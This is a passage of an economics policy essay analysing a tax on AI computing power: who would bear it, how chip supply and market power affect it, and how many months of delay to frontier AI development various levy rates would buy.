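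ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* argues that a compute tax would hold back productivity growth. American output per hour often grew by more than 3 percent a year in the 1960s, but official projections for 2025 to 2035 put growth at 1.4 percent. ITIF expects AI to help close that gap and a compute tax to get in the way, especially for small firms. It also argues that revenue from wage taxes is in no danger of disappearing and that mass unemployment is unlikely. Those two points matter for a tax meant to fund the government or protect jobs, but they have little bearing on one meant to reduce the risks of frontier models.

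Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, takes the opposite view. According to Albrecht, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that a compute tax is a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". Albrecht agrees that the tax would slow automation but sees that as a loss. The model by Rebelo and colleagues gives Johnson some support, because it justifies a temporary tax while workers who cannot retrain are still in the labor force. Johnson's stated concern is automation, though, and a government could share it without believing that frontier models threaten anyone's life.

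### Harm to others

The theorem assumes that whoever buys an input pays its full cost. Suppose the packing robots give off fumes that do $4,000 of damage a month to each factory's neighbors. Counting this damage, the robot method costs $12,000 instead of $8,000, while half the factories could do the work by hand for $10,000. The same 50 percent tax makes exactly those factories switch. Without the fumes, the tax wasted $2,000 at each of them, but with the fumes it saves $2,000 at each, or $100,000 in total.

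People who want to slow frontier AI believe that it resembles the robots with fumes. They fear that a future model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, or escape human control. A lab would bear only a small part of such a loss. If a company worth $500 billion caused $100 trillion of damage, slightly less than the world produces in a year, a court could recover at most half a percent of it. The lab therefore has too little reason to avoid the risk, and a Pigouvian tax would make up the difference:

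tax on a training run = expected harm to others − expected benefit to others

If the people who fear a catastrophe are right, less frontier training is a benefit of the levy, so not all of the lost training is waste. The comparison with steel omits this benefit.

The right tax rate is hard to choose. The earlier training run involves 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a rental bill of $33 million. If it raises the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by one in a million, the expected harm is $100 million. Ignoring the run's benefits to others, the right tax would be about $4.17 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, or three times the rental bill. If it raises the chance by one in 100 million, the right tax would be about 4 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 3 percent of the bill. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well enough to choose between these rates, so a government might prefer a limit on computing.

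Albrecht points out that the sum could even be negative. A company that makes or uses chips may teach others how to do so more cheaply, and a technology as widely useful as electricity leads to inventions whose value its makers never collect. If these benefits outweigh the harm, the government should subsidize computing. Albrecht is skeptical of arguments from side effects in either direction, because people can assert whatever benefit or harm suits them. That is a fair criticism of anyone who names an exact rate, but a rate of zero also rests on a guess that the harms and benefits to others cancel out.

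Runs that use the same number of FLOP can also differ in harm. Suppose one lab expects to earn $40 million from a model that does $50 million of expected harm, while another expects to earn $20 million from a harmless weather model. If the government charges each lab the average harm, $25 million, the dangerous run goes ahead because it is still profitable, and the weather lab cancels. Society still loses $10 million on the dangerous run, and it also loses the $20 million that the weather model was worth. A tax above $40 million would stop the dangerous run but also the weather model, so in this example no single rate does better than having no tax.

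If the largest training runs are the most dangerous, a government can reduce this problem by taxing only runs above a threshold, as in the earlier example of a FLOP tax. This would exempt most weather models, but it would also exempt a small training run that gives an existing model a dangerous capability. A tax on all chips or electricity is much less precise because it also falls on inference and on buyers such as weather services. The production-efficiency argument is therefore strong against a broad tax on chips but weaker against a tax on the largest runs.

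Even a well-aimed levy delays useful products along with dangerous ones. If AI would raise annual productivity growth from 1.4 to 3 percent for ten years, and a levy postponed this by one year, output would be about 1.6 percent lower for roughly a decade. In a $30 trillion economy, about the size of America's, the loss would be $480 billion a year, or about $5 trillion in all. To justify that loss, the delay would have to reduce the probability of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 5 percentage points. For a catastrophe ten times as costly, half a percentage point would be enough. A year's delay reduces the probability only if someone uses the time to make the technology safer or to prepare for it.

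### Revenue or restraint

Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that taxes on AI, like the gasoline tax, face a conflict between raising money and changing behavior.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that labs would spend $10 billion a year on training without a tax, and that each 10 percentage points of tax would cut the computing they buy by 5 percent of the original amount.

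| Tax rate | Computing bought, before tax | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 billion | $0 |
| 50% | $7.5 billion | $3.75 billion |
| 100% | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| 150% | $2.5 billion | $3.75 billion |
| 200% | $0 | $0 |

Tax rates of 50 and 150 percent raise the same amount, but the first reduces training by a quarter and the second by three quarters. A finance ministry would never set the rate above 100 percent. A government that wanted to stop as much training as possible would set it at 200 percent, even though it would collect nothing.

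If a levy on training paid for continuing programs, such as the public jobs in Casar's bill, every canceled run would leave them short of money, and legislators would have a reason to keep the rate low enough for training to continue. A government that wanted to slow development would therefore do better to spend the money on one-time expenses or return whatever came in to taxpayers.

Some objections to a compute tax do not apply when the aim is to slow development. Albrecht cites Korinek's estimate that the tax "would raise a little bit of money". That is a serious weakness if the tax is meant to fund a basic income, but not if it is meant to slow training. A tax on windfall profits may suit a plan to raise money, but it would not slow the labs because, as Gordon and Patel explain, taxing only unexpected gains does not reduce the investment that produced them.

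Slowing AI could also reduce the revenue from other taxes. Gordon and Patel report projections by the economists Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner in which AI lowers American federal debt three decades from now by 39 to 49 percent of GDP, mainly because a larger economy produces more tax revenue. Without AI's effect, the debt would reach 175 percent of GDP by 2056. A levy that delayed those gains could cost the treasury more in other tax revenue than it collected from the labs.

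## Who would bear a compute levy, and would it reduce computing at all?

A compute levy slows a frontier lab only if the lab bears some of the cost. If the chip seller pays the levy out of its own profits, the lab buys as many chips as before. Critics of robot taxes worry about incidence, or who ultimately bears the tax, because the wrong people may end up poorer. The incidence of a compute levy also affects whether it slows development.

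### Who bears a tax on machines

A robot tax can hurt the robot's maker, its buyer, the buyer's customers, and the buyer's workers. Critics worry most about the workers. Albrecht argues that when capital is in elastic supply, meaning that investors readily move their money elsewhere, a capital tax ends up lowering wages instead of profits.

If investors can earn 8 percent a year elsewhere, and a tax costs 2 percent of a robot's price each year, they will pay only for robots that earn at least 10 percent before tax. Investors still get their 8 percent, but firms install fewer robots, and the people who would have worked with the additional robots produce and earn less.

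*Taxation and the Vanishing Labor Market in the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2020) describes a result from the 1980s, when the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd each showed that a government should not tax capital at all in the long run, even if it cares mostly about inequality. The result rests on strong assumptions, and Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning have since shown that it can fail even within the original models.

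Think tanks make the same case less formally. ITIF's *New report warns against taxing robots* (2019) predicts slower growth in productivity, wages and GDP, and the Center for Data Innovation argues that workers would lose the higher wages and lower prices that automation brings. Brookings adds that firms that adopt robots create more jobs than other firms, though possibly at those firms' expense.

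But robots also replace people. Merler's *Taxing Robots?* summarizes an argument by the economist Tyler Cowen that workers could gain from the tax. If firms readily switch from robots to people when robots become more expensive, the tax might help workers more than a wage subsidy would, because employers can capture part of a subsidy by paying less. The tax's effect therefore depends on whether the robots firms forgo would have helped workers or replaced them.

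In both arguments, the tax affects workers because firms buy fewer robots. Critics who say workers will bear the tax therefore assume that it slows automation.

Most of the evidence on who bears taxes on capital comes from corporate income taxes. The Congressional Budget Office's working assumption is that workers bear a quarter of the federal tax and owners of capital bear the rest. In *Who Benefits from State Corporate Tax Cuts?* (2016), Suárez Serrato and Zidar estimated that workers get 30 to 35 percent of the benefit, firm owners about 40 percent and landowners the rest. *Do Higher Corporate Taxes Reduce Wages?* (2018), a study of German towns by Fuest, Peichl and Siegloch, found that workers bear about half of the tax. In *Corporate Taxes and Retail Prices* (2020), Baker, Sun and Yannelis estimated that customers bear about 31 percent.

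The workers' share thus ranges from a quarter to a half. Capital can leave a town or a state more easily than it can leave a country, so workers probably bear less of a national tax than the local studies suggest.

Evidence on equipment makers is more useful for AI chips. In *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods* (1998), Austan Goolsbee found that a 10 percent tax credit on equipment raised its price by 3.5 to 7 percent, so manufacturers captured a third to two thirds of a subsidy meant for their customers. The effect was largest where manufacturers had long order backlogs or little competition from imports. A tax works like a subsidy in reverse, so makers of scarce equipment would probably bear much of its cost.

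### The rule for a competitive market

In a market with many buyers and sellers, two elasticities determine who bears a small tax. Let eD be the elasticity of demand, written without its minus sign. Let eS be the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which sellers cut production when the price they receive falls by 1 percent.

A tax of t percent opens a gap between the two prices. If the buyers' price rises by b percent, the sellers' price falls by t − b percent. Buyers then want eD × b percent fewer units, and sellers want to make eS × (t − b) percent fewer. The market settles where these two cuts are equal:

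eD × b = eS × (t − b)

Solving for b gives the buyers' share of the tax, and multiplying b by eD gives the fall in quantity:

buyers' share = b/t = eS/(eS + eD)

fall in quantity = t × eS × eD/(eS + eD)

In the gasoline example, eD was 0.4 and drivers bore 75 percent of the tax, which implies an eS of 1.2. The second formula gives the same 6 percent fall in sales as before.

For a 20 percent tax on chips and an eD of 1, the results depend heavily on supply:

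| Supply elasticity (eS) | Buyers' price | Sellers' price | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | −20% | No change |
| 0.25 | +4% | −16% | −4% |
| 4 | +16% | −4% | −16% |
| Unlimited | +20% | No change | −20% |

The formulas are approximations that work best for small taxes. If both elasticities stay constant, the exact falls in the two middle rows are 3.6 and 13.6 percent.

With a supply elasticity (eS) of 0.25, chipmakers bear four fifths of the tax and labs get nearly as many chips as before. This result would please a politician who wants rich chip companies to pay, but the levy would hardly slow frontier development.

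A levy can also fail to slow computing much when the labs bear most of it. If eS is 4 but labs need chips so badly that eD is 0.1, the labs bear 98 percent of the tax and buy 2 percent fewer chips. The fall in quantity is always less than t times the smaller of the two elasticities, so a levy slows computing substantially only if both buyers and sellers respond to price.

### How flexible is the supply of chips?

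The supply of AI chips is probably close to fixed in the short run. Nvidia, the largest seller, depends on other companies to manufacture its chips and supply their memory, and it orders far in advance. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* reported in August 2026 that Nvidia had committed to buying up to $160 billion of memory. Its total supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter ending in late October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The $390 billion is about 13 times what the products it sold that quarter cost to make.

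Nvidia has promised to pay for so many parts that a levy would give it little reason to make fewer chips next year. It also could not quickly make many more if prices rose.

Supply is still growing fast. Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, reports that Nvidia expects revenue to grow 75 percent in the fiscal year ending in January 2028, up from an earlier forecast of 70 percent. This forecast doesn't show whether supply is elastic, because elasticity depends on how many fewer chips Nvidia would make if it received less for each.

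Rental prices also point to a shortage. The H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022, rented for $2.69 an hour in early August 2026 and $3.28 a month later, according to a Korean news report, 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Its successors, the H200 and B200, rented for $4.56 and $6.75. Old chips normally get cheaper, but companies that could not get enough new ones were turning to the H100. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent from October 1, according to Scott (2026), *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

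Advertised rates can exaggerate the shortage. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the median advertised price was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74.

A cloud company with a building full of H100s will charge the highest price at which it can rent them all out. If that price is $2.74 an hour, a 20 percent levy does not make customers willing to pay more, so the company still charges $2.74 and keeps $2.28. Electricity for each chip costs about 14 cents an hour, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so renting out the chip is still much more profitable than switching it off.

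Sometimes a seller charges less than buyers would pay and keeps a waiting list. A levy could then raise the buyers' price by the full 20 percent without reducing sales, because the next company in line would take any chip that another gave up. A higher price for labs therefore doesn't prove that a levy is reducing total computing.

### When the seller has market power

Nvidia has some freedom to set its prices, whereas the competitive rule assumes that no seller does. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8 percent, so products it sold for $100 cost about $25 to make. After research and other operating expenses, it had $77.5 billion left.

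Nvidia could easily afford to absorb a levy. If it had paid 20 percent on all its data-center sales that quarter without raising prices, the levy would have cost it $17.9 billion. Its operating income would still have been $59.6 billion, more than its revenue in the same quarter a year earlier.

Whether the seller would choose to absorb the levy depends on how its customers respond to price. Consider a chip that costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, which is about Nvidia's margin. At that price, customers buy 30,000 chips, and each $1,000 increase loses the seller 1,000 sales. Without a levy, $40,000 is the most profitable price, earning the seller $900 million after production costs. At $39,000 or $41,000, it would earn $899 million.

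A levy of $8,000 per chip raises the most profitable price from $40,000 to $44,000. The seller passes on half of the levy, and sales fall by 13 percent. A levy of 20 percent of the seller's price, which would also be $8,000 at the original price, raises the most profitable price only to $41,000, and sales fall by just 3 percent.

The percentage levy is weaker because it mostly takes a share of revenue. If chips cost nothing to make, the seller would choose the price that brought in the most revenue, and a levy that took a fixed share of that revenue would not change the price. The higher the seller's margin, the closer the seller is to this case.

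With a different pattern of demand, the levy would have a much larger effect. Suppose that customers always cut their purchases by about 1.33 percent when the price rises by 1 percent, however high it already is. A seller facing such customers makes the most money by charging four times its cost, including any levy per chip. It would also start at $40,000, but would respond to a levy very differently:

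| Customers' response | Levy | New price | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fewer chips per $1,000 | 20% | $41,000 | −3% |
| 1,000 fewer chips per $1,000 | $8,000 per chip | $44,000 | −13% |
| 1.33% fewer chips per 1% | 20% | $48,000 | −22% |
| 1.33% fewer chips per 1% | $8,000 per chip | $72,000 | −54% |

Nobody knows which pattern is more accurate, so a government can't predict from Nvidia's margin alone whether a 20 percent levy would cut chip sales by 3 percent or 22 percent. In both patterns, a fixed charge per chip reduces sales more than a percentage levy does. A government that wants to slow computing should therefore prefer the fixed charge, ideally scaled to each chip's performance so that sellers can't reduce what they owe by making fewer, more powerful chips.

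These figures assume that the seller can make as many chips as it wants. If it could get only 24,000 made, then in the first pattern it would sell them all at $46,000, and an $8,000 levy would change neither the price nor the number sold. A fixed charge would reduce sales only if it exceeded $12,000 per chip, and a percentage levy only if it exceeded 120 percent. A modest levy may therefore have no effect on prices or sales during a shortage.

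Economists who want to raise revenue see this as an advantage. An economic rent is income above what is needed to get someone to do something, such as the extra profit from a monopoly. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out that a tax on rents doesn't distort behavior, although rents are hard to identify in practice. Land is the standard example, because taxing it does not reduce the amount that exists. A levy that came entirely out of Nvidia's rents would therefore be an excellent way to raise money, but it would not slow AI.

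The levy might have more effect over several years, because Nvidia and its suppliers can design fewer new chips or build fewer factories if they expect lower profits. But at a margin near 75 percent, making another chip would remain very profitable even after a 20 percent levy.

### Labs that design their own chips

Google designs its own AI chips and trains its Gemini models on them, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have designed chips too. A company that uses its own chips doesn't pay Nvidia's margin, so a percentage levy would cost it less. If Google paid $12,000 to have a chip made that did the same work as a $40,000 Nvidia chip, a 20 percent levy would be $2,400 instead of $8,000.

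Google would probably bear most of that cost itself, however, because it has no chip seller with a 75 percent margin to share it. The difference matters more with a fixed charge. If two equally powerful chips each carried an $8,000 levy, Google's cost would rise from $12,000 to $20,000, or 67 percent, while a lab buying from Nvidia would pay only 10 percent more under the first pattern of demand above. Google's chip would still be much cheaper, but the levy would deter Google more than the lab from buying additional chips.

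If a levy covered only chips that one company sells to another, Google would pay nothing. Nvidia would then have to absorb more of the levy to keep its customers from switching to their own chips.

### Tariffs and export fees

Existing taxes on chips provide little evidence of how much of a compute levy would be passed on to buyers. The American tariff exempts chips for domestic data centers. There is also a fee on chip sales to China, but secwatch.observer reports that Nvidia's current forecast includes no revenue from data-center computing there.

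Broader tariffs offer some evidence about who would bear a compute levy. In *The Impact of the 2018 Tariffs on Prices and Welfare* (2019), Amiti, Redding and Weinstein found that American buyers bore nearly the full cost of the 2018 tariffs. They later found that foreign steelmakers eventually cut their prices, so American buyers bore only about half the cost of the steel tariffs.

American buyers often bear most of a tariff because foreign sellers can find customers elsewhere. Similarly, if only the United States taxed AI chips, Nvidia could sell more of them in other countries instead of cutting its American price. American labs would then pay more and get fewer chips, but the total number in the world might hardly change. If every country that buys many chips imposed the levy, Nvidia could not shift its sales this way and would have to bear more of the levy itself.

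### A levy on training alone

A levy on training could reduce training even if the total number of chips were fixed. No study has found this, but it can be inferred from the incidence formulas and because labs can use many of the same chips for training and inference.

Suppose a lab could earn $3.00 from an hour of inference on one of its chips but expects an hour of training to be worth $3.40, so it trains. A levy of 60 cents an hour on all chip use does not change that choice, because training is still worth 40 cents more than inference. If the levy applies only to training, the lab keeps $2.80 from training and $3.00 from inference, so it switches the chip to inference. It would keep training if it valued an hour of training at $5.00.

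The competitive rule can show how much training would fall. Training, which here includes experiments, can get more chips only by taking them from inference, and it can give up chips only if inference uses them. With a fixed number of chips,

supply elasticity for training = (inference's share of chips/training's share) × demand elasticity for inference

If both demand elasticities are 1, a 20 percent levy on training has these effects:

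| Training's share of chips | Supply elasticity for training | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 | −4% | +16% |
| 50% | 1 | −10% | +10% |
| 20% | 4 | −16% | +4% |

A levy on all uses of the same chips would reduce neither.

The relevant R&D share of compute depends on how easily chips move between companies. If a lab can shift chips only among its own projects, its own share matters. R&D took about 71 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, and with that split the levy would cut R&D compute by about 6 percent and increase inference compute by about 14 percent. If labs could easily rent their chips to other companies, the market-wide share would matter instead. That share may be lower, because many companies that use AI don't train models, and the levy would then have more effect.

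The lab also needs customers for the extra inference. If its users are already reaching their usage limits, it can raise those limits. If they wouldn't want more answers even at a lower price, the elasticity of demand for inference is close to zero. The lab then has no better use for its chips than training, so it will keep training and pay the levy.

A levy on training could also speed up automation in the short run, because it would move chips to inference and make AI cheaper to use. Someone who shares Simon Johnson's wish to slow automation might therefore oppose it. Labs could also spend some of the revenue from the extra inference on later research. Over time, though, chips would earn less, so companies would have less reason to buy new ones.

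### Investors, customers and smaller developers

If Nvidia absorbs a levy, its shareholders bear it. Nvidia paid them $28.1 billion through dividends and share buybacks in the quarter described above, and a levy of $17.9 billion would take up much of that. Labs would bear little of this directly, although Nvidia also invests in some of them and might have less to invest. If a levy reaches an unprofitable lab, it falls on the lab's investors or its research budget, as a token tax would.

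How much of the levy the lab's customers pay depends on what the government taxes. Albrecht's point that the cost spreads to every product built on AI is more convincing for a levy on inference than for one on training. If a lab spends 40 cents on computing to serve $1 worth of tokens, a levy that raises the cost of computing by 20 percent adds 8 cents to the cost of each additional dollar of sales, so the lab has a reason to raise its price.

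A levy on training is more like a fixed cost. Once the model exists, the levy doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so a lab that has already chosen its most profitable price would gain nothing by raising it. The levy would affect customers mainly by delaying better models. They might eventually pay more if it drove some labs out of business and left the others with less competition.

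Faivre and Cen warn that a poorly designed AI tax can burden companies it was not meant for, and small developers are an obvious example. A levy on new chips spares the chips that large labs and cloud companies already own. If it makes new chips more expensive, those companies gain because their existing chips become more valuable too. A start-up that rents chips by the hour pays the higher price immediately, while a lab with a long fixed-price contract doesn't pay more until the contract ends.

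Exempting small buyers from the levy would not fully protect them, because they would still pay the higher market price for rented chips. A levy only on large training runs would be better for them. Large labs would train less, so they would need fewer chips or rent some out, and a university or start-up could rent computing for less than before.

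## How much delay would a given tax rate buy?

Suppose chip sellers absorb part of a tax on computing and the rest raises the price labs pay. Labs then buy less computing than they otherwise would. But their computing was already growing fast and keeps growing afterward, so the tax only delays when they reach any given amount.

### The delay from a permanent levy

If a lab's computing doubles every six months and a levy cuts it in half, the lab is always one doubling behind, which is six months. More generally,

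delay = n × ln(1 + t)/g

Here t is the price rise as a fraction, ln is the natural logarithm, g is the growth rate of computing, and n is the elasticity of demand for computing without its minus sign. This is simple arithmetic rather than a published estimate, and it assumes n is the same at every price.

Computing that doubles every six months grows at ln(2)/6, or about 0.116 a month. If n is 1, the delays are:

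| Price rise for labs | Delay if computing doubles every 6 months | Delay if it doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 months | 1.7 months |
| 20% | 1.6 months | 3.2 months |
| 50% | 3.5 months | 7.0 months |
| 100% | 6 months | 12 months |
| 300% | 12 months | 24 months |

If sellers absorb half of a 20 percent levy, the first row applies. The faster computing grows, the less time a levy buys.

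A levy on new chips takes a while to have its full effect, because a lab keeps the chips it already owns. If a 100 percent levy halves the lab's purchases from the first day, the lab is 4.1 months behind after one year and 5.5 months behind after two.

A constant levy delays labs by a fixed amount of time, however long the levy lasts. Without a levy, a lab whose computing quadruples every year goes from 100 units to 400 in one year and 1,600 in two. If a 100 percent levy on all computing halves these amounts, the lab has 50, then 200, then 800. Its computing still doubles every six months, so it stays six months behind where it would have been without the levy.

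### A levy that slows growth

To slow the growth of computing, a government has to keep raising the levy. Halving the growth rate means that computing doubles once a year instead of twice. If n is 1, the price including tax must then double every year relative to the price without tax:

| Years after the start | Levy | Computing without the levy | Computing with the levy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
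| 0 | 0% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 100% | 400 | 200 | 6 months |
| 2 | 300% | 1,600 | 400 | 12 months |
| 3 | 700% | 6,400 | 800 | 18 months |
| 4 | 1,500% | 25,600 | 1,600 | 24 months |

To stop growth altogether, the tax would have to quadruple the price of computing every year, which means a rate of 300 percent after one year and 1,500 percent after two.

A fixed charge per FLOP would grow as a share of the rental bill as computing gets cheaper, but still too slowly. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an Epoch AI figure that computing per dollar improves by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, the $24 million charge on the earlier training run would go from 72 percent of the rental bill to about 95 percent in a year. The price including tax would rise by only 13 percent relative to the untaxed price, while halving growth requires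 a 100 percent rise.

If labs know that a tax on chip purchases will rise next year, they have a strong reason to buy chips now, which would speed up their computing at first. A tax on use, such as a charge for electricity or FLOP, gives them much less reason to stock up.

### Why n might be 1

All these delays are proportional to n, which no one has measured for frontier labs. Contest theory offers one reason to expect a value near 1. Suppose several identical labs compete for a fixed prize, such as leadership of the AI market, and each lab's chance of winning equals its share of their total computing. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a contest of this kind, adding spending on safety and the risk of a disaster.

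Without those additions, a lab that buys X units of computing at price r expects to gain

prize × X/total computing − r × X

With N labs that all buy the same amount, one more unit raises a lab's chance of winning by (N − 1)/(N² × X). Each lab keeps buying until that extra chance is worth no more than the price:

prize × (N − 1)/(N² × X) = r

Multiplying both sides by X gives the lab's total spending:

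r × X = prize × (N − 1)/N²

The price of computing does not appear on the right-hand side, so each lab spends the same amount whatever the price. If three labs compete for a prize worth $90 billion, each spends $20 billion. When the price doubles, the $20 billion buys half as much computing, which is what n = 1 means.

Labs spend the same amount on computing at any price because only relative amounts of computing matter in the contest. If every lab halves its computing, no lab's chance of winning changes. The result also holds if computing has diminishing returns, as in the model by Jensen and colleagues, although labs then spend less in total.

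The levy doesn't make the labs poorer in this model. Each lab still spends $20 billion for the same chance at the same prize, but part of that money now goes to the treasury instead of the chip sellers.

Real labs may respond more or less than this. A better model can earn more whatever rivals have, so the prize may grow with computing. If a lab's revenue rose with the square root of its own computing and it faced no competition, n would be 2. But if a lab believes that a model below a certain size is worthless, it will pay almost any price to reach that size, and n will be close to zero until it gives up. The calculation also assumes that every competitor pays the tax, which foreign rivals might not.

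### How other companies respond to taxes on equipment

Tax breaks for ordinary equipment offer some evidence on n. In *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, Zwick and Mahon (2017) used tax returns from more than 120,000 firms to study two periods when Congress let American firms deduct more of the cost of equipment immediately. Immediate deductions are worth more for long-lived equipment, which firms otherwise deduct slowly, so Zwick and Mahon compared industries that buy long-lived equipment with industries that buy short-lived equipment.

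They estimate that the tax break raised investment by 10.4 percent in 2001–2004 and by 16.9 percent in 2008–2010. With every firm weighted equally, the elasticity was 7.2. Large firms responded less, and the same conversion gives an elasticity of about 4.4 for the largest 5 percent. Those firms make more than 60 percent of the investment in the sample and are the most similar to the companies that buy AI chips.

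Firms invested more only if the tax break gave them cash right away. In one of Zwick and Mahon's examples, a firm buys $1 million of computers and can deduct an extra $400,000 in the first year. This is worth only $20,000 in the long run, but it cuts that year's tax by $140,000. Firms with losses, which had no tax to save that year, did not invest more. A compute levy would take cash immediately, even from an unprofitable lab, so the lab could not ignore it as firms with losses ignored the tax break.

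The tax breaks were temporary, however, and some firms may have bought early what they would have bought later anyway. If so, a permanent levy would have a smaller effect than these elasticities suggest.

Estimates from the 2017 American tax reform are somewhat lower. In *Firm Investment and the User Cost of Capital*, Hartley, Hassett and Rauh (2025) compared 93 types of assets, from machinery to software, and found that investment falls by 1.8 to 3.3 percent when the "user cost" rises by 1 percent. The user cost is what it costs a firm to own an asset for a year, including interest, wear and tax. A levy that raises the price of a chip by 20 percent also raises its user cost by about 20 percent.

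These studies compare firms or assets that gained more from a tax change with others that gained less. The response is smaller when a tax affects everyone. Chodorow-Reich's review *The Neoclassical Theory of Firm Investment and Taxes* (2026) concludes that a single firm's long-run elasticity is about 3 or more, but that a whole economy's is between 0.65 and 1.7. A single firm that buys more machines can hire more workers to use them. If all firms do this, they compete for the same workers, so additional machines are worth less.

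*Tax Policy and Investment in a Global Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Smith and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar gap. Firms with the average tax change in 2017 raised domestic investment by 20 percent, but in the paper's model the country's capital stock grows by only 7 percent in the long run.

Government agencies have often relied on a lower range, 0.5 to 1, from a 2002 survey of the evidence. Chodorow-Reich shows that economists have used this range for several different quantities, and that the implied effect of a tax on investment varies by a factor of five or more depending on the quantity.

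| n | Basis | Delay from a 20% price rise | Delay from a 100% price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Whole economy, low end | 1.0 months | 3.9 months |
| 1 | Contest for a fixed prize | 1.6 months | 6 months |
| 1.7 | Whole economy, high end | 2.7 months | 10 months |
| 3 | Single firm, long run | 4.7 months | 18 months |
| 4.4 | Largest firms, temporary tax break | 6.9 months | 26 months |

The first three rows are probably the best guide, because all the frontier labs in a country would pay the levy. But those labs employ few people and can hire from other industries, so the limited supply of workers restrains them less than a whole economy, and n could be higher. The right-hand column is much less certain than the one before it. The tax changes in these studies were usually worth a few percent of the price of equipment, and nobody knows whether a 100 percent price rise would have a proportionate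 effect.

### From less computing to later models

A lab with half as much computing does not progress half as fast. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, offers a way to convert one into the other. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period at a pace of

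pace = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

K is the lab's total computing, x is the share it uses to make models more capable, and φ(F) is the productivity of research, which rises as better models help build their successors. Gan sets ε at 0.5, so a lab needs four times the research computing to advance twice as fast.

Gan also assumes that computing doubles every six months and that research becomes ten times as productive over the period. A lab that spends 50 percent of its computing on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on customers then takes 18 months. If it halves the research share to 25 percent, its pace at any given date and capability falls to 1/√2, or 71 percent, of what it was. The new duration, T, follows from Gan's formula:

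2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/25) × (2^(18/12) − 1) = 3.59

Halving research delays the lab by only 4.1 months, to T = 22.1 months. The lab's computing keeps growing in the meantime, so it does the later, harder work with more chips.

The model has no tax and no price of computing. Labs choose how to divide a supply of computing that grows at the same rate whatever they do. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) mentions that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research, but his question is about how to spend the revenue.

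Still, the formula applies to a levy on capability research, because the pace depends only on x multiplied by K, so halving research computing has the same effect as halving x. If n is 1, a 100 percent levy therefore delays the end of the period by 4.1 months, and a 20 percent levy by 1.0 month.

These delays are shorter than the 6 and 1.6 months in the first table. Under the 100 percent levy, the lab always has the research computing it would have had six months earlier without the levy. But it also gets some research done during the first six months, and that work counts toward the goal. This early work matters less over a longer period. If reaching the goal would take 36 months without a levy, the delay is 5.4 months, and it approaches six months for longer periods. This limit doesn't depend on ε, because when research responds weakly to computing, a levy slows it less, but the growth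 of computing also does less to help the lab catch up.

The formula also shows how much a rising levy adds:

| Levy on research computing | Delay to an 18-month period | Delay to a 36-month period |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 100% | 4.1 months | 5.4 months |
| Rising from zero, doubling the price every year | 4.5 months | 16 months |

A government that expects the critical period to be short gains little from the rising levy, because the levy is still low for much of that time.

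### Why labs race, and what it would take to slow them

Gan mainly asks why competing labs move so fast. In the model, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. Faster research also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three labs' businesses, but each lab counts only a third of the risk it adds. A lab deciding alone would slow down by a month only if this reduced the accumulated risk by at least 33 times as much as the labs would require if they decided together. Most of that difference comes from the competition for the prize.

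If the labs could agree on a common rule, they would cut research to 0.06 percent of their computing and take 69 months instead of 18. If only one lab cut its research that far, its rivals would reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. A levy would also apply to all the labs at once, but with n = 1, it would have to be about 83,000 percent to cut research from 50 to 0.06 percent of computing. A 12-month delay, which requires a research share of 7.7 percent, would take a levy of about 550 percent.

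Gan assumes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. That would fall to 66 percent if all three labs halved their research, and to 47 percent with the 12-month delay. These results describe one scenario and are not forecasts. The 75 percent and the 18 months are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that labs would spend half their computing on research. The model also leaves out revenue from customers and the cost of computing, so it can't predict how labs would react to a levy.

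### Better algorithms

Labs can also make progress by using their computing more efficiently. The amount needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year, according to an estimate that Barnett cites. If a levy did nothing to slow these improvements, capability would depend on the growth of computing and algorithms together:

delay = n × ln(1 + t)/(g + a)

A threefold improvement each year makes a equal to ln(3)/12, or about 0.092 a month. For n = 1, a 100 percent levy then delays a given capability by 3.3 months instead of 6, and a 20 percent levy delays it by 0.9 months instead of 1.6.

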